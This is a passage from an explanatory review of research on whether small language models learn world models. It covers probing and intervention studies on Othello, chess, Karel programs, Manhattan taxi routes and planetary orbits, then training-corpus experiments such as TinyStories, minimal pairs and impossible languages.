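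The interventions show that the model's next move depends on its representation of the board, but not that it always relies on the whole board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the full board first became readable with the layer at which the correct set of legal moves did. From about the 30th move, the legal moves were often readable at an earlier layer than the board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Near the end, most empty squares are likely to be legal, so a simpler calculation may be enough. Yet editing the board representation still worked in these positions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the model may have several ways of finding legal moves and use more than one at a time.

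### Chess

Li and colleagues took the idea for Othello-GPT from work on chess. In 2021, Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues had shown that a language model trained on chess moves learned to predict legal moves and appeared to track the board. They did not examine how the model represented the board.

*Mixture of Masters* (2026) describes earlier chess work in which linear classifiers read the positions of the pieces and the strength of the players from a GPT-style model trained on game transcripts. The moves determine the board position but not a player's strength, which is a different kind of hidden state. Estimating strength still helps to predict the next move, because weak and strong players choose differently. *Emergent World Beliefs* (2025) reports that another study edited the board features of a chess model and changed its move probabilities in the expected direction.

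Recent work puts more emphasis on finding errors. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tests chess models on adversarial sequences, chosen to expose mistakes. Some of its search methods use a linear decoder that assigns each square one of 13 labels (six types of piece for each side, or empty) and measure how far the decoded board is from the true one. *Tracking World States with Language Models* (2025) instead judges only the moves a model generates, since researchers often have no access to a model's activations. *Chess-World-Model* (2026) trains models directly to track the board across ten million games. This training is useful for comparing designs, but it provides little evidence about what a model learns from moves alone.

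### Programs in a grid world

Programs involve hidden states, and there is a clear test of whether the whole output is correct. *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs* (Jin and Rinard, 2023) uses a simplified version of Karel, a teaching language in which a robot moves around an 8 × 8 grid. The programs have no loops or conditions, only five operations: move forward, turn left, turn right, put down a marker and pick one up.

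Jin and Rinard trained a 350-million-parameter transformer from scratch on 500,000 random programs of six to ten operations. Each training example contained five starting grids, the five grids that resulted from running a program on them, and then the program. The examples never showed the grids between the start and end of a program, so these were the hidden states.

In the generation test, the model received new pairs of starting and final grids and wrote a program by greedy decoding. A program counted as correct if it turned all five starting grids into the right final ones, and the model succeeded 92.4% of the time. The model had to find a program that fitted new grids, but the program need not have been new. There are only 15,625 possible sequences of six operations, and nearly all of them would have appeared in training if the five program lengths were equally common there.

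The generated programs were also shorter on average than the training programs, even for tasks that Jin and Rinard had created with programs of the usual length. Random programs contain unnecessary steps, such as a left turn followed immediately by a right turn, so a shorter program can often produce the same result. Jin and Rinard acknowledge that greedy decoding partly explains the difference. But the generated programs became correct more often as training went on while remaining shorter than the training programs, which is hard to explain if the model was only imitating the surface statistics of whole programs.

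Jin and Rinard then trained classifiers to read three facts about the current hidden state from the activations: the direction the robot was facing, its position relative to the start, and whether an obstacle was in front of it. At the end of training, average accuracy was 63% for a linear classifier and 82% for the largest classifier. In the second half of training, accuracy rose almost in step with the share of correct programs.

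These readings are much less accurate than those from Othello-GPT, and the best come from nonlinear classifiers, so the objection about the classifier is more serious here. The activations might only record the operations so far, and the classifier might learn to carry them out. To test this, Jin and Rinard kept the programs and activations the same but changed what the operations meant. In one version, they swapped left and right turns. In the other, they gave all five operations new meanings, so that "turn right" meant "move" and "move" meant "turn left", for instance. They ran the programs under the new meanings and trained new classifiers to predict the new states. If the activations only recorded the operations, the new states should be as easy to predict as the old ones.

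| Classifier | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All meanings changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One hidden layer | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two hidden layers | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Accuracy fell in every case, so Jin and Rinard reject the idea that the activations hold only a record. But the size of the drop is hard to interpret. With all meanings changed, four of the five operations are turns, compared with two originally, so the robot's direction may be harder to work out. The swapped version is a fairer comparison because it produces a mirror image of the same task, but there the largest classifier lost only 1.7 points. We would also expect a small drop if the model represented the original state, since a classifier could mostly recover the new state by reflecting the old one. The evidence therefore supports some representation of the hidden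 state, but the classifier could still account for much of the 82%.

Jin and Rinard call this method an intervention, but it changes the labels the classifier has to predict, not the model's activations. It helps separate what the model represents from what the classifier learns. Unlike the Othello edits, it cannot show that the model uses the hidden state to choose its next token.

They also ruled out recall of states from training as the full explanation. Every training program had at least six operations, so the training text never showed the state after only the first one to five. The classifiers could read those early states too, although a bump in accuracy for the robot's direction at the sixth operation suggests that the model was also recalling some answers.

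The evidence that the model represents states it has yet to reach is weaker. For the state two operations ahead, the largest classifier scored 77.3%, while a baseline that always predicts no change from the current state scored 75.6%. For the state one operation ahead, the classifier did worse than the baseline, although the baseline has the advantage of being given the exact current state.

### A collection of local rules

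Accurate readings and successful edits do not show how a model works out the hidden state. A person writing an Othello program would probably use one general procedure that follows each line outwards from the new disc and flips any discs the new one has trapped. In 2024, Lin and colleagues proposed that Othello-GPT instead uses many separate rules of thumb, each covering a small part of the board.

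In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) describe a single neuron (one of the units that make up a layer) that follows a rule like this: if the opponent has just played A4, and there are discs on B4 and C4, mark B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule doesn't check what colour those discs were or whether the move trapped them, so it will sometimes be wrong, and other parts of the model would have to correct it.

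Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from up to four successive questions about the board and the last move. In the sixth of the eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The model still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced neurons of this kind with their trees, but removing the neurons reduced its accuracy much more.

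Singh and colleagues also tested whether the neurons contribute to the specific patterns that their decision trees describe. A move to a given square can be legal because of a pattern along a diagonal, for example, or a different pattern along a row. They switched off the neurons associated with one pattern and compared positions where that pattern made the move legal with positions where another one did. For squares outside the central 4 × 4 area, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the first group and 8% of the second. So the neurons do contribute to these patterns. But in about two thirds of the relevant positions the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms must also be at work. They cite later research that found circuits for flipping discs across the whole board, which small decision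 trees would not capture.

These results conflict less than they may seem to with the idea that the model tracks the board. The trees take the state of the board as their input, so a neuron in the sixth layer that detects a legal diagonal is using information about the board that earlier layers have already computed. The dispute is mainly about those earlier layers, where the evidence for local rules is weaker. Singh and colleagues say the first layers appear to build the board in a more distributed way.

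A commenter on the post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* suggested that a collection of rules may be close to the best solution available to this kind of model. Updating the board after every move takes up to 60 sequential steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers. The model also has a separate token for every square and no built-in way to apply one rule to all of them. Local rules that run in parallel may suit these constraints better than the procedure a person would write.

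Local rules can still be abstractions in the sense used here, because they apply to games that were not in the training text. The low error rate on games that opened with C5 fits a general procedure and a large set of local rules equally well. A general procedure should work on any board, while local rules should fail on boards where they conflict or none of them applies. An average over random games can hide these failures if such boards are rare. Small errors also can't build up in a test that checks only the next move, as they can in a test of whole continuations.

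## Street maps and orbits: testing whole continuations

The Othello tests mostly covered one move at a time. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a model can do very well on such tests and still have learned little about its source. They compare whole continuations instead, mainly in models that give taxi directions in Manhattan.

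### Why legal next moves can mislead

Their simplest example is a version of Connect-4 in which players take turns dropping discs into seven columns until the board is full. Four in a row doesn't end the game, so a move is legal whenever its column has room. Suppose each column has 1,000 places and a model picks a column at random, ignoring the board. The model picks a legal move in over 99% of positions. A column can hold anything from 0 to 1,000 discs, so if we count every possible board once, a given column is full in one board out of 1,001.

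Vafa and colleagues prove that a model with the right set of next tokens in every state also has the right set of complete sequences. But a nearly perfect score doesn't mean the model has nearly learned the source, because two different boards can allow the same moves for a long time. If no column on either board has more than 400 discs, for example, any sequence of 600 moves is legal on both. Researchers have to look more than 600 moves ahead to find out whether a model distinguishes the two boards.

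### Two tests based on automata

The source in this example is a deterministic finite automaton, which has a finite set of states, a set of tokens, and a rule that gives the next state for each state and token. In Connect-4, the state is the number of discs in each column. Playing column 3 raises its count by one, and playing a full column leads to a "reject" state that no later move can leave. For the taxi routes, the state is the current intersection and the destination, which makes about 21 million combinations.

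The Myhill–Nerode theorem, from the 1950s, connects states to continuations. In the smallest automaton for a source, two histories lead to the same state only if exactly the same continuations are valid after both. If they lead to different states, at least one continuation is valid after one history and not after the other, although it may be long. Vafa and colleagues derive two tests from this:

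- Compression: histories that reach the same state must allow the same continuations.
- Distinction: histories that reach different states must not.

To test compression in the taxi models, the researchers pick a state and two histories of equal length that lead to it. The model generates 30 continuations of the first history, and they check whether it would also accept them after the second. A model accepts a continuation if it gives every token in it a probability above 1%. If the model rejects any of the continuations, the pair scores zero.

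For distinction, they pick two different states and look for separating continuations, the shortest ones that are valid after the first history but not after the second. They compare the true ones with those that the model accepts only after the first history:

recall = true separating continuations that the model also separates / all true separating continuations

precision = the model's separating continuations that are truly separating / all of the model's separating continuations

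The random Connect-4 player shows why both tests are necessary. It treats all histories alike, so it passes the compression test perfectly but has zero recall on the distinction test.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa and colleagues used a map with 4,580 intersections. Each training sequence gives an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as N or SW. They built three training sets:

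- Shortest paths: 2.9 million routes (120 million tokens) between the pick-up and drop-off points of real taxi rides.
- Noisy shortest paths: 31 million routes (1.7 billion tokens) between such points, with random changes to the street lengths to imitate traffic.
- Random walks: 91 million routes (4.7 billion tokens) that follow a random street at every intersection.

They trained models with GPT-2's design at two sizes, 89 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and for each dataset analysed the size that predicted held-out routes better. This was the smaller model for shortest paths and the larger for the other two datasets.

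| Measure | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal next turn | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Location read by a linear classifier | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Compression precision | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| Distinction precision | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.99 |
| Distinction recall | 0.20 | 0.24 | 1.00 |

These models do very well by the usual standards. With greedy decoding, they produced valid routes for 96 to 99% of new origin-destination pairs, and 97% of the shortest-path model's routes were the shortest possible. Yet all three did badly on compression. The random-walk model scored 100% on it when the continuations were one turn long but 50% when they ran to the end of the route, so a next-token test would have missed the problem.

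The compression score is strict, however. If each continuation had an independent 2.3% chance of failing, about half of all pairs would fail at least once in 30 attempts. A score of 0.50 therefore doesn't mean the model treats half of its continuations inconsistently.

### Reconstructed maps and detours

To see what the errors looked like, Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by 6,400 of the random-walk model's routes. Their program uses real streets wherever it can. When a route contains an impossible turn, the program adds whichever street of up to half a mile lets it follow the rest of the route for longest. The map has streets that leave an intersection in one direction and end up in another, and many that would need flyovers.

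The control was a set of valid routes with turns changed at random, at the same error rate as the model's. The map reconstructed from these routes was much closer to the real one than the map from the model's routes, so the model's errors are not just isolated slips. But the model could still have learned the right map and sometimes tracked its location on it incorrectly. The rest of a route still fits the true location after a random change. After a tracking error, the model's later turns may fit a different part of the city, and the program that reconstructs the map has to add a street that leads there.

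The detour test has more practical consequences. At each turn, the researchers replaced the model's choice, with a fixed probability, with a random legal turn that still left a route to the destination. The table shows the share of valid routes.

| Chance of a detour at each turn | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
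| 10% | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| 75% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 |

The average shortest path has about 38 turns, so with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, roughly a third of the routes should include at least one detour. About a third of the shortest-path model's routes were invalid, so a single detour may have been enough to make the model produce an invalid route in most cases.

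### Why random data exposes more structure

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the two original versions of Othello-GPT. The version trained on random legal games scored 0.98 on compression, 0.99 on distinction precision and 1.00 on distinction recall. The version trained on championship games scored 0.00, 0.65 and 0.27 on the same measures. When they replaced 10% of the moves with random legal ones, the championship model completed 5% of its games without an illegal move, compared with 97% for the other model.

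Random data covers situations that purposeful behavior avoids. A model trained on shortest paths gets no examples of what happens after a wrong turn, and strong Othello players rarely make most of the legal moves. A model can predict shortest paths or expert games well without learning all the legal moves. In a random walk, any street out of an intersection may come next, so the model has to give some probability to all of them.

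The tests are also somewhat unfair to the models trained on purposeful data, because the standard is the whole street map. Legal but pointless turns never occur in the shortest-path training set, so a model that rejects them has learned its training data correctly but gets a lower distinction recall. In the noisy set, earlier turns give some information about which streets have heavy traffic, so two histories that end at the same intersection may justify different continuations. Traffic can't explain the ordinary shortest-path model's compression score of 0.10, since the shortest way onwards doesn't depend on how the taxi arrived. But the test histories came from random walks, and many of them were probably unlike anything in that model's training set.

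The random-walk model also had about 39 times as many training tokens as the shortest-path model. Data quantity alone is unlikely to explain the results, because the noisy-path model had 14 times as many tokens as the shortest-path model, and more parameters, but did no better on compression. In Othello the two explanations are harder to separate, because the championship training set was also far smaller.

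### How the probability threshold affects the scores

A language model gives almost every token some probability, so the researchers have to set a threshold above which a token counts as accepted. With the usual threshold of 1%, a pair of histories fails if a turn has a probability of 1.1% after one history and 0.9% after the other. The table shows how the random-walk model's scores changed with the threshold in a smaller set of trials.

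| Threshold | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01% | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.0001% | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

At a very low threshold, the model accepts almost everything, so compression looks nearly perfect but recall falls sharply. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model's map is incoherent at every threshold. That seems too strong for the 0.01% threshold, where the model comes much closer to passing than its headline score of 0.50 suggests. Accepting tokens by top-p with p = 0.999 gave a similar result, with 0.73 for compression and a perfect score for distinction. The shortest-path model's recall never rose above 0.29 at any of these thresholds, so the advantage of random data is much better supported than the exact scores.

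The same paper includes a test of large language models that is now mainly of historical interest, because the models are several generations old. Vafa and colleagues gave models such as GPT-4 and Llama 3 puzzles about where three people were sitting. They prompted each model with two sets of clues that left the same seating plans possible, then checked whether it accepted the same further clues after both. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 on compression. Vafa and colleagues write that no model exceeded 40%, but their own table gives 53% for the largest version of Qwen 1.5.

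### A good map and an unreliable sense of position

Some of the random-walk model's weakness came from too little training. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, trained their own models on the same routes for six passes instead of one. An ordinary transformer then scored 0.65 on compression and produced valid routes 85% of the time with 75% random detours.

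They also tried a second training goal, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next internal state from its current state and the next token. This pushes the transformer to summarise the whole history in its current state. Ordinary training creates less pressure to do this, because the transformer can use attention to retrieve information from earlier tokens. The change raised compression to 0.71 and the share of valid routes under detours to 95%. The false streets in the reconstructed map were sparse and mostly short.

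Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the original 1.5-billion-parameter random-walk model and judged its map much more favorably. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations when the taxi was there and subtracted the average over all intersections, which gave them a direction in the activations for that intersection. Using these averages, they could read the taxi's location with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections.

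They then tested whether the model used this information. They took a taxi one move from its destination and edited the model's activations to place the taxi at a different intersection, also one move from the destination but in another direction. The model chose the correct turn for the new location in 93% of 200 cases, compared with 8% when the edit used random intersections. To test for streets, they inserted the activation direction for an intersection, fed the model a legal turn, and measured which intersection's activation direction grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77% of streets and in the top five for 93%. The evidence for streets is therefore somewhat weaker than the evidence for individual intersections, which is very good.

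Beckmann and colleagues trace most of the illegal turns to the model losing track of the taxi's location. The directions that represent the more than 4,500 intersections overlap, because most of their variation lies in 244 of the model's 1,600 dimensions. If the signal for the true intersection is weak, the signal for a wrong one can be stronger, and the model may output a turn that is legal at the wrong intersection but not at the true one. The signal for the true intersection drops sharply when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such positions make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the positions in the map-reconstruction test.

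This also changes how to interpret the compression test. The researchers checked 146 pairs of histories, including 94 that failed the test, and read the correct shared intersection after both histories in every pair. The model therefore represented both histories as leading to the same place, and the failures arose during the continuation. When the researchers moved the destination further away without changing the histories, compression fell from 0.98 to 0.17.

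Strengthening the signal for the correct location after every turn raised compression from 0.52 to 0.69 and success with adversarial detours (the legal turns that the model considers least likely) from 63% to 72%. This is good evidence that a weak signal causes some of the failures, but the edited model was still far from perfect. The favorable result also holds only for the random-walk model. In the shortest-path and noisy-path models, the researchers could read only 13% and 17% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy, so the original conclusion still looks reasonable for those two.

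A failed compression test is therefore a good predictor of problems in long outputs, but it helps little in identifying what has gone wrong inside a model. Researchers can also apply the same idea to the model's activations. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) measures how many active neurons two prompts share when they lead to the same state. It reports average scores close to 1 for both compression and distinction in transformers that write out intermediate steps.

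### Testing what a model learns next

The Myhill–Nerode tests only work for sources with a finite number of states, which rules out many scientific problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test based on inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when several fit the data. The test judges a model by what it learns from further training, so it is not strictly a generation probe.

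For a finite source, the researchers give every state a random label of 0 or 1. They train a copy of the model on 100 labeled histories, have it label new ones, and repeat the process with 100 different labelings. A model that organises histories by state should do well on two measures:

respecting state = P(same predicted label | same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(same predicted label | different states)

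The researchers rescale both scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A transformer trained on 20 million Othello games chose legal moves 99.9% of the time but scored only 0.70 and 0.62. A network of the same design with no Othello training scored higher, at 0.71 and 0.84.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the trained model groups boards by their legal next moves. The second score was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues later found a similar grouping in the taxi model, where intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. They regard this grouping as partly useful, since confusing two such intersections often doesn't change whether the next turn is legal. Their results also show that a model can group states this way and still represent each one separately.

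In another experiment in the Othello study, the researchers trained the model to say whether black or white had more discs. It reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for a network that had not trained on Othello, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model learned little about the board. Random labels may be a poor match for how the model stores a board. If it represents each square separately, as the earlier probing work suggests, it will tend to give similar boards the same label, which lowers its score for distinguishing states.

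### Planetary orbits

In the best-known experiment from the 2025 paper, Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens. Each sequence lists the positions of the sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals, with each coordinate rounded to one of 7,000 values. The model predicted new orbits almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999 (an R² of 1 means the predictions explain all the variation).

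Newton's law gives the force between a sun and a planet with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r:

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The researchers trained the model further to predict this force. They gave it 1% of the true values for our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. They then used a larger set of simulated systems and ran a program to search for a formula that fit the model's predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples, such as F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and none resembled Newton's law. The same search recovered the correct law every time when it was applied to the predictions of a simple nearest-neighbor method that had been given the true masses, positions and velocities.

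The nearest-neighbor result shows that the search works, but it's not a fair benchmark for the transformer, which couldn't work out a small planet's mass from the positions because the mass has almost no effect on the orbit. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known force values from each test system in the training data. They also trained another model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, and the search again failed to find Newton's law, so the missing masses aren't the only cause of the failure.

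Liu, Sanborn and colleagues argue in *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) that much of the problem came from how the coordinates were turned into tokens. Each of a coordinate's 7,000 possible values is a separate token, and before training, the model represents neighboring values as no more alike than any other two. Even after the model had trained on 20 billion tokens, predicting the coordinates linearly from its token representations gave an R² of only 0.86. A model that represents positions this inaccurately can't reliably calculate the distances on which the force depends.

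They therefore trained new transformers on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding a little noise to the earlier positions so that the models learned to handle their own small errors. What these models represented depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, linear classifiers could recover the dimensions of the elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998), but the force less well (about 0.9). With only two positions, the pattern reversed, and the classifiers could recover the force with an R² of about 0.999.

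Two positions are enough because, over short intervals, Newton's laws determine a planet's next position from its current and previous ones. With a longer history, a model can instead fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue the curve, as Kepler's laws allow. The models with longer histories also made more accurate predictions. A model that doesn't represent forces may therefore have learned a different regularity that suits its task better, rather than merely memorising orbits.

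The reply doesn't fully answer the original study. Liu and colleagues gave every sun the same mass, which makes the force depend only on the planet's position. They also chose the two-position limit because they already knew the form of Newton's laws. Their evidence that the models represent forces comes from linear classifiers, not interventions.

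## Simple English and edited English training texts

Unlike a board game or a street map, English has no exact rules to check a model's output against, but researchers can still control the training text. They either commission a corpus of very simple English or edit an ordinary corpus, then train a small model on the result.

### Stories for very small models

In 2023, models of around 125 million parameters, such as the smallest GPT-2, could rarely write more than a few words of coherent English. In *TinyStories*, Eldan and Li (2023) asked whether the models were too small or their training text too broad. They had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 write short stories using only words that a typical three- or four-year-old would understand. Because the stories would otherwise have been very repetitive, even at a high temperature, they included a random verb, noun and adjective from a list of about 1,500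 words in each request, and sometimes also asked for features such as dialogue or a bad ending.

Eldan and Li trained models of about 1 to 80 million parameters on these stories. Each model completed about 50 story openings, ten times each, at a temperature of 1, and GPT-4 graded the completions out of ten. The table shows some of the average grades.

| Model | Grammar | Consistency with the opening | Creativity |
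|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, smallest size | 5.4 | 4.3 | 3.7 |
| GPT-2, 774 million parameters | 6.4 | 6.0 | 4.3 |
| TinyStories model, one layer | 7.4 | 7.3 | 6.0 |
| TinyStories model, eight layers | 8.6 | 9.3 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4 | 8.8 | 9.9 | 8.2 |

The two TinyStories models in the table use 768 numbers to represent each token, as the smallest GPT-2 does. Across all the models, grammar grades levelled off at a smaller model size than consistency grades did. The comparison with GPT-2 is uneven because the openings came from children's stories and GPT-2 had trained on web pages. The comparison shows that a small model can write coherently about a narrow range of subjects, but it doesn't show that the model has learned more English than GPT-2.

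To check for memorisation, Eldan and Li cut 100 training stories after about 40% of their length and had the models finish them. The new endings had little in common with the originals, and most of their four- and five-word sequences did not appear in the training text. This is good evidence that the models were not copying whole stories or changing only the names. But a model might take the plot of a training story and change all the details, and Eldan and Li call this kind of copying "almost impossible to quantify".

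Eldan and Li came closer to testing abstraction with a second TinyStories corpus, in which instructions precede each story. They removed every example that combined a plot summary with a list of required words. A 33-million-parameter model trained on the rest could still follow both instructions together, although they give only one story as an example.

The grades are harder to trust because GPT-4 both helped write the corpus and graded the output. A model that imitates the corpus well will also write like GPT-4, and its grade may partly reflect that resemblance. Some individual grades were also odd. In one story opening, a girl called Lucy is stuck after her ladder falls. In the one-layer model's completion, Lucy climbs the ladder and rescues Lucy, and GPT-4 gave it 7 out of 10 for consistency. Averaging over hundreds of completions reduces random errors like this one, but not any general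 preference for GPT-like prose.

### A less formulaic corpus

*Parameterized Synthetic Text Generation with SimpleStories* (Finke, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2025) found that 59% of the TinyStories texts contain "once upon a time". The phrase also affected a one-layer model trained on TinyStories, whose strongest direct link between two tokens went from the start of a text to "once".

The replacement corpus, SimpleStories, contains about two million stories in English and as many in Japanese, all written by GPT-4o-mini. Each prompt specified a topic, theme, style and narrative feature, as well as the first word's initial letter and part of speech. The most common four-word phrase in the English stories, "took a deep breath", appears in only 7.5% of them.

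Finke and colleagues also measured repetition in sentence patterns by replacing every word with its word class. Every TinyStories text they examined contained at least one of the corpus's 100 most common six-word patterns, compared with 89% of SimpleStories texts. So a model trained on TinyStories could write many five-word sequences that aren't in its training data by putting new words into familiar patterns.

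Their models have between 1.25 and 35 million parameters, and they claim to have produced grammatical language with a smaller model than anyone had before. Comparing model sizes requires care because the sizes in the TinyStories model names exclude the parameters that convert tokens into activations. TinyStories-33M has 68 million parameters when those are included.

A GPT-based judge again graded the generated stories, so the problem with the grader remains. The SimpleStories models scored higher overall, but TinyStories-33M nearly matched the best of them on grammar. Much of the improvement came from how the text was divided into tokens. Replacing GPT-2's vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens with one of 4,096 raised the 35-million-parameter design's coherence score by 26.7 points on a 100-point scale.

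### What a minimal pair measures

Researchers who edit ordinary English training text usually want to know whether a model has learned one construction, which may almost never appear in text the model generates freely, so they tend to use minimal pairs instead. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one feature, and only one of them is grammatical. The model passes if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. Random guessing would score 50% on average, and the result doesn't depend on decoding settings.

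Minimal pairs and generated text can give different results because a minimal pair only tests which of two sentences the model gives a higher probability. Suppose that after "We spent" a model gives "a beautiful five days" a probability of one in a million and "a five beautiful days" one in ten million. The model passes the test, but under pure sampling it would write the correct phrase about once in a million attempts, and with top-k sampling it might never write it.

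A model can also write nearly faultless text by keeping to constructions it handles well. McCoy and colleagues found very few agreement errors in GPT-2's new words, for example, but GPT-2 had chosen which sentences to write. A minimal-pair test makes a model score sentences it might never have produced. However, the model can pass or fail for irrelevant reasons, such as one sentence containing more common words.

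### Removing a construction from the corpus

Removing a construction from the training text and then testing the model on it gives much better evidence of abstraction than searching the model's output for copied text. If the model still assigns a higher probability to the correct form than to an incorrect one, it must have learned the form from the rest of the training text.

Misra and Mahowald (2024), in *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, did this for phrases such as "a beautiful five days", which are unusual because "a" normally goes with a singular noun. They used the 100-million-token BabyLM corpus, which contains about as much language as a child might encounter. They found 2,448 such phrases in about 0.02% of its utterances, removed them, and trained 12-layer transformers from scratch. They replaced the lost text with extra copies of other utterances so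 that every model saw the same number of tokens.

They tested the models on 2,027 phrases that people had rated as clearly acceptable and that did not occur in training. Each phrase had four faulty versions, which put the number before the adjective or left out the article, the adjective or the number. To keep common words from deciding the result, they scored each phrase as follows:

score = (1/n) × log(P(phrase | preceding words) / P₁(phrase))

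Here n is the length of the phrase, P is the model's probability, and P₁ is the probability based only on how often each token occurs. The model had to score the correct phrase above all four faulty versions.

The models were right about 70% of the time when trained on the full corpus and 47% of the time when the construction was removed from it. Models that counted runs of two or four words scored 0% even with the full corpus. Misra and Mahowald give chance as 6.25%, which treats the four comparisons as independent, but all four involve the same correct phrase. If the five scores were random draws from one distribution, the correct phrase would come first 20% of the time, which is still well below 47%.

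Their search might have missed some examples, since it found 17 of the 18 in a hand-checked sample. To test whether a few missed examples could matter, they put 300 of the phrases in the full corpus into a faulty word order and left the others unchanged. This made almost no difference to how well the model did on either the faulty order or the correct one. In another version, they changed all the phrases to the order "five beautiful a days". The resulting models scored about 43% on the correct English order, which they had never seen, while models tested on the faulty order they had been trained on scored 37%.

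Misra and Mahowald then removed other material to find out where the knowledge came from:

- Removing phrases that treat a quantity as a single unit, such as "a few days" or "five miles is a long way", made the unseen construction 36.5% less likely on average.
- Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days" had almost no effect, although they look most like the construction.
- Making adjectives and numbers equally common after "a" or "an" also had a large effect. In the original corpus, adjectives are 14.6 times as common there.

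Removing the same amount of unrelated text did much less damage. The first result is the best evidence for abstraction, because the models that count four-word sequences showed no such effect. But the balance of adjectives and numbers did affect those models, so part of the preference for "a beautiful five days" over "a five beautiful days" probably arises because "a" is usually followed by an adjective.

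Models trained without the construction also learned some of its finer restrictions. Like people, they gave low scores to phrases such as "a blue five pencils", where the adjective describes each object and not the group. In a final experiment, models trained on a more varied half of the examples generally learned the construction better than those trained on a more repetitive half. All these results come from sentence probabilities, and Misra and Mahowald didn't test whether any model would generate the construction.

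### English with impossible rules

A researcher can also change the rules of the whole corpus instead of removing one construction. Noam Chomsky and other linguists have claimed that language models reveal nothing about human language because they learn real languages and humanly impossible ones equally well. In *Mission: Impossible Language Models*, Kallini, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) tested whether models do learn both equally well. They trained the smallest GPT-2 design on BabyLM text and on altered versions of it, five times on each version. The table shows some of their changes applied to one sentence. For simplicity, it treats each word as a token and leaves out a marker they added to the reversed text.

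| Version | Example |
|---|---|
| English | The dog chases a red ball across the park |
| Each group of three reordered in the same way | chases The dog ball a red park across the |
| Every second word moved to the end | The chases red across park dog a ball the |
| Reversed | park the across ball red a chases dog The |
| Verb ending placed four words after the verb | The dog chase a red ball across -s the park |

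They also shuffled whole sentences, either at random or with one fixed order for each sentence length.

Kallini and colleagues first measured perplexity on new sentences from the same version as the training text. English always had the lowest perplexity. Random shuffling gave the highest, followed by fixed shuffling of whole sentences and then by shuffling within small groups, with smaller groups giving lower perplexity. The reversed versions had perplexities much closer to that of their English control, and the differences for the displaced verb endings were minimal.

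For the verb endings, they therefore used a more specific measure, surprisal, which is −log₂ of the probability a model gives to a token. An ending with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of one bit, and one with a probability of 1% has 6.6 bits. Surprisal was lowest when the ending came directly after the verb. Models also learned to predict the ending four tokens later, but less well, and they did worst when the distance was measured in words.

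Interventions on the activations showed that all three kinds of model had much the same way of carrying the subject's number to the place where the ending belonged. The model with normal endings did this almost perfectly after about 1,500 training steps, earlier than the others. None of these tests used generated text.

Kallini and colleagues suggest that GPT-2 favors languages in which words that help to predict each other are close together, a property they call information locality. This preference would explain why reversal, which keeps neighboring words together, does so little harm.

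### What slower learning shows

Part of the evidence from perplexity doesn't measure learning, because a random shuffle adds information that no learner could predict. Nine different words can appear in 362,880 orders, so a shuffle adds up to 18.5 bits to a nine-word sentence, or about 2 bits per word. That alone could multiply a perfect learner's perplexity by about four. Fixed shuffles and reversals don't have this problem, because each altered sentence corresponds to exactly one English sentence and a perfect learner could predict both equally well overall. *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026) avoids perplexity for this reason. It applies the same edits to the training text and to a set of minimal pairs, then compares scores on the pairs.

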